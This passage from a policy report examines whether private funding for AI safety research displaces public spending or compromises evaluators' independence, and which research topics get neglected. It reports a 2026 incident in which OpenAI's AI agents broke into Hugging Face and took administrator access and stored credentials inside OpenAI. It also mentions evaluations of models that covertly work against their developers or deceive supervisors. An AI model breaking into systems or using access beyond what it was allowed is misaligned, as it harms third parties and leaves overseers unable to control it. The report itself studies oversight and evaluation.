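Money that governments move out of health when aid arrives may still be put to good use. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) argues that a sensible government would spread any extra income across schools, roads and hospitals, so it is surprising how much aid stays in health. Federal grants to American state and local governments also displace between 10 and 75 cents of the recipients' own spending per dollar. In Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, however, governments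 seem to have spent more of their own money on HIV when donors did. The paper suggests that aid may displace less government spending when it extends a programme than when it pays for something the government was already doing.

Governments might also fail to restore their own spending when outside funding falls. Dieleman and Hanlon (2013), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, studied 119 countries over 16 years. When aid to a government rose by a dollar, its own health spending fell by 62 cents. When aid fell by a dollar, they found no clear change, but the estimate is so uncertain that governments might have replaced all of the lost aid or none of it, so funders can't count on governments to step in later.

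Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, used newer figures for 105 countries and counted the Gates Foundation's grants together with official aid. When health aid given through a government rose by 1 per cent, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026 per cent the following year, relative to the size of the economy. At the sample's average levels of aid and spending, that is very roughly 16 cents less government spending for each extra dollar of aid. The effect disappeared when they measured spending per person instead, so even this modest estimate is shaky.

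| Study | Extra money | Change in the government's own spending per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Sav | Private gifts to US public colleges | −$0.83 |
| Heutel | Private gifts to US nonprofits | No effect found |
| Lu and colleagues | Health aid through governments | −$0.43 to −$1.14 |
| Lu and colleagues | Health aid through other organisations | Increase |
| Dieleman and Hanlon | Rising health aid through governments | −$0.62 |
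| Federspiel and Borghi | Health aid through governments | About −$0.16 |
| Federspiel and Borghi | Health aid through other organisations | No effect found |

In these studies, governments cut back when the money reached a body they already paid for, such as a state college or a health ministry, but not when donors gave it to somebody else. Federspiel and Borghi's explanation is that a government can respond only to money it knows about. That is probably too simple for AI safety, where a minister can read about a $160 million grant in the news. But if the grant goes to a nonprofit, the minister still has no budget line to cut.

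### The World Health Organization

The WHO is an international body that governments created and fund. Its members pay dues based on their wealth and population, but it now depends heavily on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others, who usually specify what the money is for.

Governments' dues fell from 46 per cent of the WHO's funding in 1990 to 21 per cent in 2016 and 2017, according to *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*. The Gates Foundation gave the WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* (2025). These figures alone do not show that governments paid less because the foundation gave more.

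According to *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* (M’ikanatha and Welliver, 2021), governments froze their dues to the WHO in the early 1980s and stopped adjusting them for inflation and exchange rates in 1993. The Gates Foundation only began giving in 1998, so it can't have been why governments started restricting their funding.

It could still be one reason they carried on. Without its grants, the WHO might have had to close programmes that governments cared about, and they might have agreed to pay more. No one can observe what they would have done. The falling share of dues also makes governments' cutbacks look larger than they are, because much of the voluntary money comes from governments too. Some of them moved from paying dues, which the WHO can spend as it sees fit, to making gifts whose use they control.

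Governments eventually raised their WHO dues, by 20 per cent in the 2024–25 budget and by another 20 per cent in May 2025, according to WHO (2025). The second rise came after the United States, the largest funder, announced it was leaving. That rise should bring in $90 million a year, against a funding gap of $1.7 billion, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. At a pledging event that month, the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $57 million and Switzerland $80 million. Governments were therefore willing to pay more while foundations were also paying more, though neither came close to replacing the American contribution.

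### The nuclear fuel bank and matching grants

A private donor can also try to get governments to pay. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, offered $50 million of the investor Warren Buffett's money to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. The money was for a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which nuclear power stations use as fuel. A country that could draw on the reserve if its supplier cut it off would have less reason to build an enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs.

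The offer required the agency to raise another $100 million and approve the reserve. Buffett called the fuel bank "inherently a governmental responsibility" and hoped his pledge would help governments act, according to NTI's *Sam Nunn Applauds EU Contribution to IAEA Fuel Bank*.

NTI originally gave governments two years, but they needed longer. The United States, the European Union, Norway and the United Arab Emirates contributed, and Kuwait's $10 million brought government contributions above $100 million in 2009. Including Buffett's contribution, the total was about $157 million. NTI's *A “Breakthrough” in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* reports that the agency's board approved the bank in 2010.

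Governments had talked about a fuel bank for many years without paying for one, but several joined a pooled fund after a private donor made the first offer. The offer was probably part of the reason. This does not prove crowding in, because some of them might have paid anyway, or might have taken the money from other nuclear security work.

Unlike an ordinary gift, a conditional offer can give governments a reason to contribute. In the earlier example of a project that costs 10 and is worth 4.6 to each of ten countries, at least three countries had to share the cost. If a foundation offers a third of the cost on condition that governments pay the rest, two countries are enough, because each pays 3.33 for a net gain of 1.27. If the foundation pays the full 10 without conditions, no country has any reason to contribute.

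A matching offer works only if governments believe the donor will withdraw the money if they don't contribute. Buffett could plausibly have done so, since the fuel bank was not his life's work. Coefficient Giving would find it harder because it has more money than its staff can give away and thinks AI safety is urgent. A government might reasonably guess that it would end up paying for a good project by itself.

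A research fund also needs money every few years, whereas a fuel bank has a known price and most of the expense is over once it has its uranium. Governments that joined a research fund to get a foundation's match could leave when the match ended.

### Private and public money for AI since 2022

If private money displaces public money for AI safety, public spending should have fallen as foundations gave more. The table lists the main figures from earlier in this report by the year of the decision or announcement.

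| Year | Private money | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Safety Fund begins, now over $10 million | Britain: £100 million for its taskforce |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving: $168 million | United States: up to $10 million; Canada: C$50 million over five years |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving: $351 million | Alignment Project begins with over £15 million, partly private |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving: over $1 billion expected | Britain: £500 million for testing AI, cyber defence and protecting public services |

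Public spending did not collapse as private spending grew, which counts against the idea that governments treat the two as interchangeable and aim for a fixed total. But the public figures are initial funding and one-off announcements. A proper test would need each government's annual spending on safety research.

Even with perfect figures, it would be hard to tell whether private spending displaces public spending, because both kinds of funder are reacting to the same rapid progress in AI. Suppose alarming new models lead a government to raise its target from 100 to 200 while private spending rises from 60 to 140. If s is 0.5, each private dollar displaces 50 cents that the government would otherwise have spent, so public spending rises from 70 to 130. Public and private spending both roughly double despite the displacement.

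A sudden loss of private money would be more informative. Something like it happened in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt and his charitable fund collapsed too. Five months later Britain announced its £100 million. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, in the same month as the bankruptcy, seems a much more likely reason for the government's interest in AI than a need to replace the lost donations.

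Direct evidence would be an official telling colleagues that the state could spend less because labs and foundations were already paying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that AI companies must answer for any catastrophe comes close, but it is not about research budgets. British ministers have presented private money as adding to their own efforts. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, called their support "invaluable in continuing to progress this effort", according to the UK government.

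Public statements about whether private funding has replaced public funding are weak evidence either way. A minister thanking a company for a gift is unlikely to add that it saved the government money, and one who never meant to fund alignment research might cite the labs' spending as a polite excuse. Internal budget papers from before and after a large private grant would be more convincing, particularly if they showed officials lowering a funding request.

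The studies of colleges and health aid suggest that the effect depends on who receives the money. Coefficient Giving mostly funds nonprofits and universities, and labs mostly fund their own teams. This money resembles the health aid that went to organisations outside government, which did not reduce public spending. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is different, because it went to a programme that a government institute runs. If Britain had behaved like the American states in Sav's study, it would have contributed about £4.6 million less than it had planned, but there is no evidence that it did.

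### When public researchers leave for private money

Private money can weaken a public institute without reducing its budget if staff leave for privately funded organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, lost its chief scientist when Geoffrey Irving left for Resolution.

The effect could be large if many others followed. Suppose an institute spends £10 million a year on 100 researchers at £100,000 each. If well-funded nonprofits push the going rate up to £125,000, the same £10 million pays for 80. The public would lose a fifth of this research, but a comparison of budgets would show no displacement.

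It's unclear whether the world loses anything. Irving still works on alignment, perhaps with more computing power and less paperwork, and Resolution may publish as much as the institute would have. But the government loses a senior scientist who could advise ministers and whose team could see confidential information about unreleased models, and a nonprofit can't easily replace that.

People also move from labs to public institutes. Irving worked at Google DeepMind before he joined the institute, so the government benefited from experience that a lab had paid for. Public institutes may also attract researchers partly because they can get well-paid jobs afterwards.

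One departure, even a chief scientist's, is weak evidence about a whole institute. A yearly record of who left, where they went and how long their posts stayed empty would be much more informative, especially if it included what the institute had to pay their replacements. If an institute raised salaries to keep its researchers, recorded government spending on AI safety would rise even if the institute got no more research for the money.

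## Whether private funding compromises the independence of the research

Governments can leave research to private funders only if they can trust the results. A minister who suspects that a lab shaped a study of its own model will want someone else to repeat it, so the private study replaces little public spending, however much it cost. Trust in the results depends on whether researchers can choose their methods, reach findings their funder dislikes and publish them without its consent.

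Even without asking anyone to lie, a funder can weaken the independence of research by choosing whom to fund, controlling who sees its models, restricting what researchers publish, or giving them reason to hope for another grant or a job.

### How influence works among honest researchers

A funder can skew the results of a whole field by choosing whom to fund, even if no team changes its method or hides a result. Suppose ten teams each test a model once for a hidden flaw. Five use a method that finds the flaw 80 per cent of the time, and five use one that finds it 20 per cent of the time, so on average five of the ten tests find it. If a company then pays the teams with the weaker method to run four tests each, there are 25 tests, and on average eight find the flaw, which is 32 per cent instead of 50.

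*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Its effects can outlast the grants, because researchers who receive them publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge other researchers' work.

A lab also controls who has access to its models. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems would secretly work against their developers, thinks outside testers usually get access too late. According to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks arise while a lab is using a model internally, often long before release. A test of the finished model also can't show whether the lab monitors all its systems or how it responds to a warning. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would gain from deeper access, but the argument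 holds whoever does the testing.

Contracts can restrict what researchers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and treated anything they discovered with an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI described its review as a check for confidentiality and accuracy. But an approval requirement like this would also let a company block a result because it was embarrassing, and a tester who expected that might never write up the result.

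For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined the participating companies' most capable internal models. The report came out under a looser rule. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

A tester may soften a report in the hope of winning more work or a job, and such hopes are harder to regulate than contracts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some testers may come from labs and still own shares in them. People do move between testing organisations and labs. Mikita Balesni helped to found Apollo and later joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI. Neither move shows that anyone went easy on the company,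 which fired both Balesni and Wang in the autumn of 2026.

Foundations have fewer ways to influence research than labs do, because they have no models to which they could deny researchers access. But they still choose whom to fund, and their grantees want their grants renewed.

### What company money did to research on drugs and social media

The best evidence comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) brought together 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

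The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who relied on those checks would have missed the difference in results. Companies may compare their drug with a weak rival or leave disappointing trials unpublished. They may also test drugs that are more likely to work, which would raise their success rate without any bias. A comparison of finished studies can't fully separate these explanations.

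Bak-Coleman and colleagues look at technology companies, mainly Meta. They argue from selected examples, so their paper can't show how common each problem is. In one example, two studies used different thresholds for statistical significance. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10 per cent of the time. Meta's joint research with academics on the 2020 American election used a stricter threshold. The researchers found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Trump after people left the platform. The figure for chance was 1.5 per cent before a correction for testing many outcomes and 7.6 per cent after it, so they did not count the effect as significant, though it would have met the 10 per cent threshold.

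Such corrections are good practice, so the contrast doesn't prove that Meta wanted to hide anything. It does show how much depends on choices that readers rarely notice. During the same election research, Meta was running 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which it had not disclosed when the first results appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody is measuring its pollution.

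Access to data was also a problem. Academics in an earlier Meta programme waited almost two years for data. After several papers had been published, the data turned out to omit nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. There was no sign that Meta had done this deliberately, but outsiders had no second source to check the data against.

Readers often can't tell who paid for a study. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, yet a search of OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. These figures don't show how often researchers conceal funding, because some recipients may have published nothing and others may have published several papers. Stronger evidence comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who found several authors who disclosed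 company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. They attributed this to lax habits in the field rather than deceit.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

An evaluator paid by a lab to test the lab's own model is in much the same position as a scientist running a drug company's trial, so the medical evidence applies best to this case. The 27 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly, though, because AI evaluations vary far more than drug trials and many don't end in a simple verdict that a product works.

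The concern that private funding compromises independence applies much less to mathematical proofs. A lab that pays for a proof usually has no preferred answer, and other mathematicians can check each step. The lab could still influence which theorems people try to prove, but not whether a proof is valid.

The comparison with social media applies to researchers' access to some models but not others. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and anyone with enough computing power can download an open one and study its inner workings. Facebook never gave researchers that much freedom. But a lab's unreleased models, training records and internal messages are at least as hard to see as Facebook's data, and the most worrying behaviour may appear first in the unreleased models.

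A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective, but funding could bias AI safety research towards either reassuring or alarming results. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe may sincerely favour researchers who expect to find danger, and its grantees may feel that an alarming result will help them win the next grant. A government might therefore be a little more sceptical of reassuring results paid for by labs and of alarming ones paid for by worried donors. Even a lab may not mind a finding that its model is dangerously capable, because investors could read it as a sign of a powerful product.

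### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made it public and reported it to the police.

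OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its failure. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control deceptive AI, had a $36 million grant and is funded by Coefficient Giving. Redwood's staff therefore had a foundation's support and did not depend on OpenAI for their salaries.

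But the investigators had access because OpenAI invited them, not because Coefficient funded Redwood. If OpenAI had refused, no grant would have given them its internal records. Redwood also depends on a single foundation, though that matters less when the subject of the inquiry is OpenAI.

After the inquiry, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, along with Balesni and Wang. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. They say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry while it was under way, and that colleagues are now afraid to speak.

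The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, so outsiders can't judge from it whether OpenAI was justified, but the fear it describes would matter either way. An investigator in an unfamiliar company depends on employees to explain which records exist and which ones look odd. If those employees think speaking frankly could get them fired, the inquiry will be less effective even if nobody censors its report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

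### Evaluators inside the labs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic made a similar pledge and acted on it first. In October it gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

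Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat better than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation.

Still, the early signs for independence are encouraging. In November, METR reported on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close leading labs are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The report's publication is some evidence that Anthropic could not suppress unwelcome findings, since it might well have suppressed these.

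OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a particular job.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Mainly donations |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Foundation grants; it also offers a monitoring product |
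| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A nonprofit that takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Investors, including Anthropic, and customers |

These are the organisations' general sources of money. All of them except Transluce could also have received a fee for the work at OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. METR has declined such fees from labs in the past, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

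Unlike the other three, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has an obvious conflict of interest if the company it evaluates might buy it, though the refusal is fairly good evidence that Goodfire's owners value something besides a quick sale.

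#### What the evaluators may publish

OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, the handling of disputes and the timing of publication. The evaluators write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this freedom to discuss its own limits as an essential part of the deal.

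Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI began in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

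That is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. If Transluce found that a released model behaves well but an internal one deceives its supervisors, the public would read only about the released model. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company and owns a large share of it.

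These terms are still less restrictive than the contracts OpenAI described a year earlier, because Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers that something is missing. Under the earlier contracts, testers needed written approval to publish anything.

#### Narrowing the questions

Critics have objected more to how little the evaluators will see than to the redactions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

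OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for evaluations of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to limit what four outside organisations can read. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do the job.

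The argument escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

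If Meinke is right, limiting the scope of an assessment may restrict independence more effectively than redacting its findings, because a company doesn't have to remove a finding that the evaluator never had a chance to make. An accurate but narrow assessment can also mislead readers if they take a clean result for one part of one model's training as a verdict on the whole company.

However, Apollo complained publicly three weeks into a four-month project, which an ordinary contractor would probably not have dared to do. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work is already useful, although it does not let Apollo make OpenAI widen the scope.

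### Who else could pay

Foundation money makes evaluators less dependent on the labs they evaluate. Redwood can criticise OpenAI without losing a fee, and Transluce can refuse fees from labs. But a few very large donors then decide which evaluators survive, and some of their fortunes depend partly on AI companies. Several foundations with different views would protect independence better than a single foundation with more money.

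AI labs help to pay for the AI Safety Fund, but a separate organisation, Meridian Prime, administers it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. A researcher whose work annoys one company therefore doesn't have to ask that company for the next grant. However, Koivula and Tlaie describe independent administration as the model the fund "initially adopted", so this protection may not be permanent.

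The fund is also less than a third the size of Redwood's $36 million grant. The last call for proposals that the Forum lists closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. A researcher can't build a career on a fund that opens so rarely, and the companies could choose not to refill it.

Koivula and Tlaie want a larger version that would pay for assessments of the companies themselves. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of what it invests in general-purpose AI. On capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American corporation pays its auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

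Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron as a warning. The energy company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud before it collapsed in the early 2000s. An assessor paid from a shared fund would not lose its client by writing a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. The drawback of rotation is that an assessor would have to leave soon after learning how a lab's systems work.

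Koivula and Tlaie ask companies to pay into a fund but don't propose a law requiring it. A company could therefore withdraw after a damaging report, or threaten to. A compulsory levy would remove that threat and stop a careless lab from saving money by staying out. Governments would have to pass the levy and decide how much say companies should have in running the fund.

Public money would free evaluators from depending on labs and donors, but governments have preferences too. According to AcademyHealth's *Protecting Scientific Integrity in Federal Health Research* (2026), independence in American federal health research long rested on unwritten norms that officials should not rewrite findings or cut off research they disliked. When agreement on those norms broke down, grants stalled or disappeared, and findings became subject to political review. A government that hopes to attract AI companies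 might also be unhappy if its own institute found fault with one.

A pooled fund would make such pressure harder to apply if its rules gave no single government control over appointments, grants or publication. Private donors could contribute on the same terms, so a mixed fund could be as independent as a public one.

None of these funding arrangements guarantees evaluators access to a lab's internal work. A compulsory fund could send an assessor to a lab that shows them only one part of one model's training. Evaluators would need a legal right of access to internal models, records and staff, with a court or regulator to settle disputes about trade secrets. Governments could create that right without funding any research, and it would also make privately funded evaluators more independent.

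## Which research questions private funders choose and leave out

Even researchers who are free to publish whatever they find may work only on questions that somebody will pay for. If labs and foundations all favour the same questions, private money will leave gaps, however large the total is. Counts of published papers give a rough idea of where the gaps are, and funders' calls for proposals show what research they want next.

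### What researchers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers by topic, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 about the safety of highly capable AI. The share of such papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025.

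The two studies used different categories, so the table matches them only roughly.

| Topic | Three labs, 2022–24 | Ten conferences, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and supervising models with human or AI feedback | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness, and attacking models to find weaknesses | 13% | 25% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Small models deliberately trained to misbehave | 1% | 0.1% |
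| Interactions between AI agents | 0% | 0.9% |
| Control, or limiting the harm a hostile model could do | 0% | 0.1% |

The same three topics lead both columns. Control and deliberately misbehaving models rank at or near the bottom of both, and interactions between agents make up less than 1 per cent of each. Most of the world's university researchers in the field also submit to these conferences, so company incentives can't be the whole reason for the neglect. The labs stand out mainly for testing dangerous capabilities, which is easier for people with the most capable models.

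Delaney and colleagues also predicted that labs would keep neglecting research on models deliberately made to misbehave, interactions between agents, and "safety by design", which means building new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, perhaps with mathematical proofs. The prediction about agents looked doubtful less than two years later, when Google DeepMind helped launch a $10 million programme on that subject.

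In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined how much research deals with what happens after a model's release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They then searched all the papers for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and similar areas of risk, and found matches in only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers. About 22 papers dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none of those covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

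Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a preoccupation with existential risk. That may explain the companies' 4 per cent, but universities don't sell chatbots and their share was only slightly higher. The companies also gave a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16 per cent against 12. The keyword search probably missed some relevant work. Its medical terms were words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

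Counting papers understates companies' influence. Their generative AI papers in this sample averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found something similar for AI research in general. They used acknowledgements to trace the funding of about 49,800 papers at ten conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers that acknowledged no funding.

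Gnewuch and colleagues also call company-funded research insular, because it cites other company-funded papers more often than papers with other funding do. But the difference was only about 2 per cent, which is weak evidence of insularity. Governments and nonprofits funded 51 per cent of the papers and companies only 10 per cent, although the company share may be too low because company staff may not acknowledge their employer as a funder. The data end in 2022, before most of the recent growth in safety research.

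### What the counts miss

Counting papers can misrepresent a lab's safety work. A lab may keep some of that work secret so that competitors can't copy it or attackers can't learn how to get round it, and some staff never write up their results. If a lab has ten people who publish on interpretability and fifty who build filters against biological weapons without publishing, a count of its papers would make it look like an interpretability lab.

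The amount of missing research is probably growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that company and university publications both fell between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Their study appeared in a journal in 2026, but its data end in March 2025.

A sample of conference papers can also miss foundation-funded work. Silva and Oduro found just two papers mainly about control, even though the foundation-funded Redwood Research specialises in it. Safety researchers often publish online without submitting to a conference. Policy specialists have their own journals, so the 21 policy papers in the sample are a poor measure of how much policy research exists.

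More fundamentally, none of these studies records both the topic and the funder of each safety paper. Delaney and Strauss sorted papers by the authors' employers, Silva and Oduro sorted them by topic, and Gnewuch sorted papers by funder but covered all of AI. Somebody would have to combine topic and funder records to show that a particular funder had moved the field towards a particular question.

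### What foundations ask for

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for technical work in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, ways to find hidden "backdoors" in a model, and tests of methods for controlling AI that might be hostile. In Delaney's sample, the labs had published one paper on deliberately misbehaving models and none on control, so the call is fairly good evidence that a foundation can fund what companies neglect.

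Open Philanthropy set a "high bar" for proposals in three other areas: designing more transparent kinds of model, thinking more clearly about the risks of powerful AI, and finding entirely new ways to align AI far more capable than people. It encouraged applicants to avoid these areas if they had a choice. It admitted that its list favoured subjects its evaluators knew, and did not claim that these were objectively the most important. A funder can hardly judge proposals it doesn't understand, but if it is by far the largest funder, gaps in its staff's knowledge restrict what the field can study.

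Private funders have since paid more attention to interactions between agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from the company, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm. For example, two shopping agents might each behave well in a test but together push prices up in a real market. The funders want simulated marketplaces to study such effects, research on how large groups of agents fail, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents after release.

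The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. The $10 million would pay for ten grants at the higher limit or 33 at the lower one, which is a lot for a subject with 19 papers in Silva and Oduro's sample. Google also has a commercial interest in the answers, since it expects millions of agents from different companies to trade with one another. Companies can become interested in funding a topic they once neglected when their next product depends on it.

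Foundations also pay for research on what governments should do. The Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. "Middle powers" here means countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which are unlikely to build the most advanced AI first but supply chips, talent or diplomacy. Applicants could propose ways for these countries to gain influence over AI, use that influence to make AI safer, or help the United States and China cooperate.

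Middle powers have an obvious reason to commission such research themselves. A private funder may commission it sooner, but the funder also sets the starting assumptions. Astralis, for example, thinks AI able to automate AI research will probably arrive within a decade. A ministry might also have wanted advice for slower AI progress, and researchers who expect slower progress may find it harder to win a grant. Coefficient Giving also has a separate call for work on AI governance, including policy reports, legal analysis and studies of where AI is heading.

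Company grants can tie research more closely to a product. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, offers credits worth up to $50,000 for its model-training tool (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The suggested topics include safeguards that survive the retraining of an open model. These topics are useful, but a researcher can't use the credits to pay nurses for interviews about a diagnostic chatbot.

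### How the Alignment Project chose

The Alignment Project combines public and private money, so its grants can help show whether mixed funding goes to different research than private funding does. Its first 60 grants went to projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, according to UK AISI. Coefficient's 21 areas were mostly experiments on language models, and only one was explicitly theoretical. The Alignment Project's economics grants would have been hard to fit into any of those areas, though Coefficient allowed some projects outside them.

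This comparison slightly favours the mixed fund, because a list of funded projects is usually more varied than a list of topics a funder says it wants to fund. The Alignment Project also funded only alignment research, so it supported no work on misinformation or on how chatbots affect their users. According to the UK government, the project's advisers included a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research, so private organisations helped to shape the public fund's choices.

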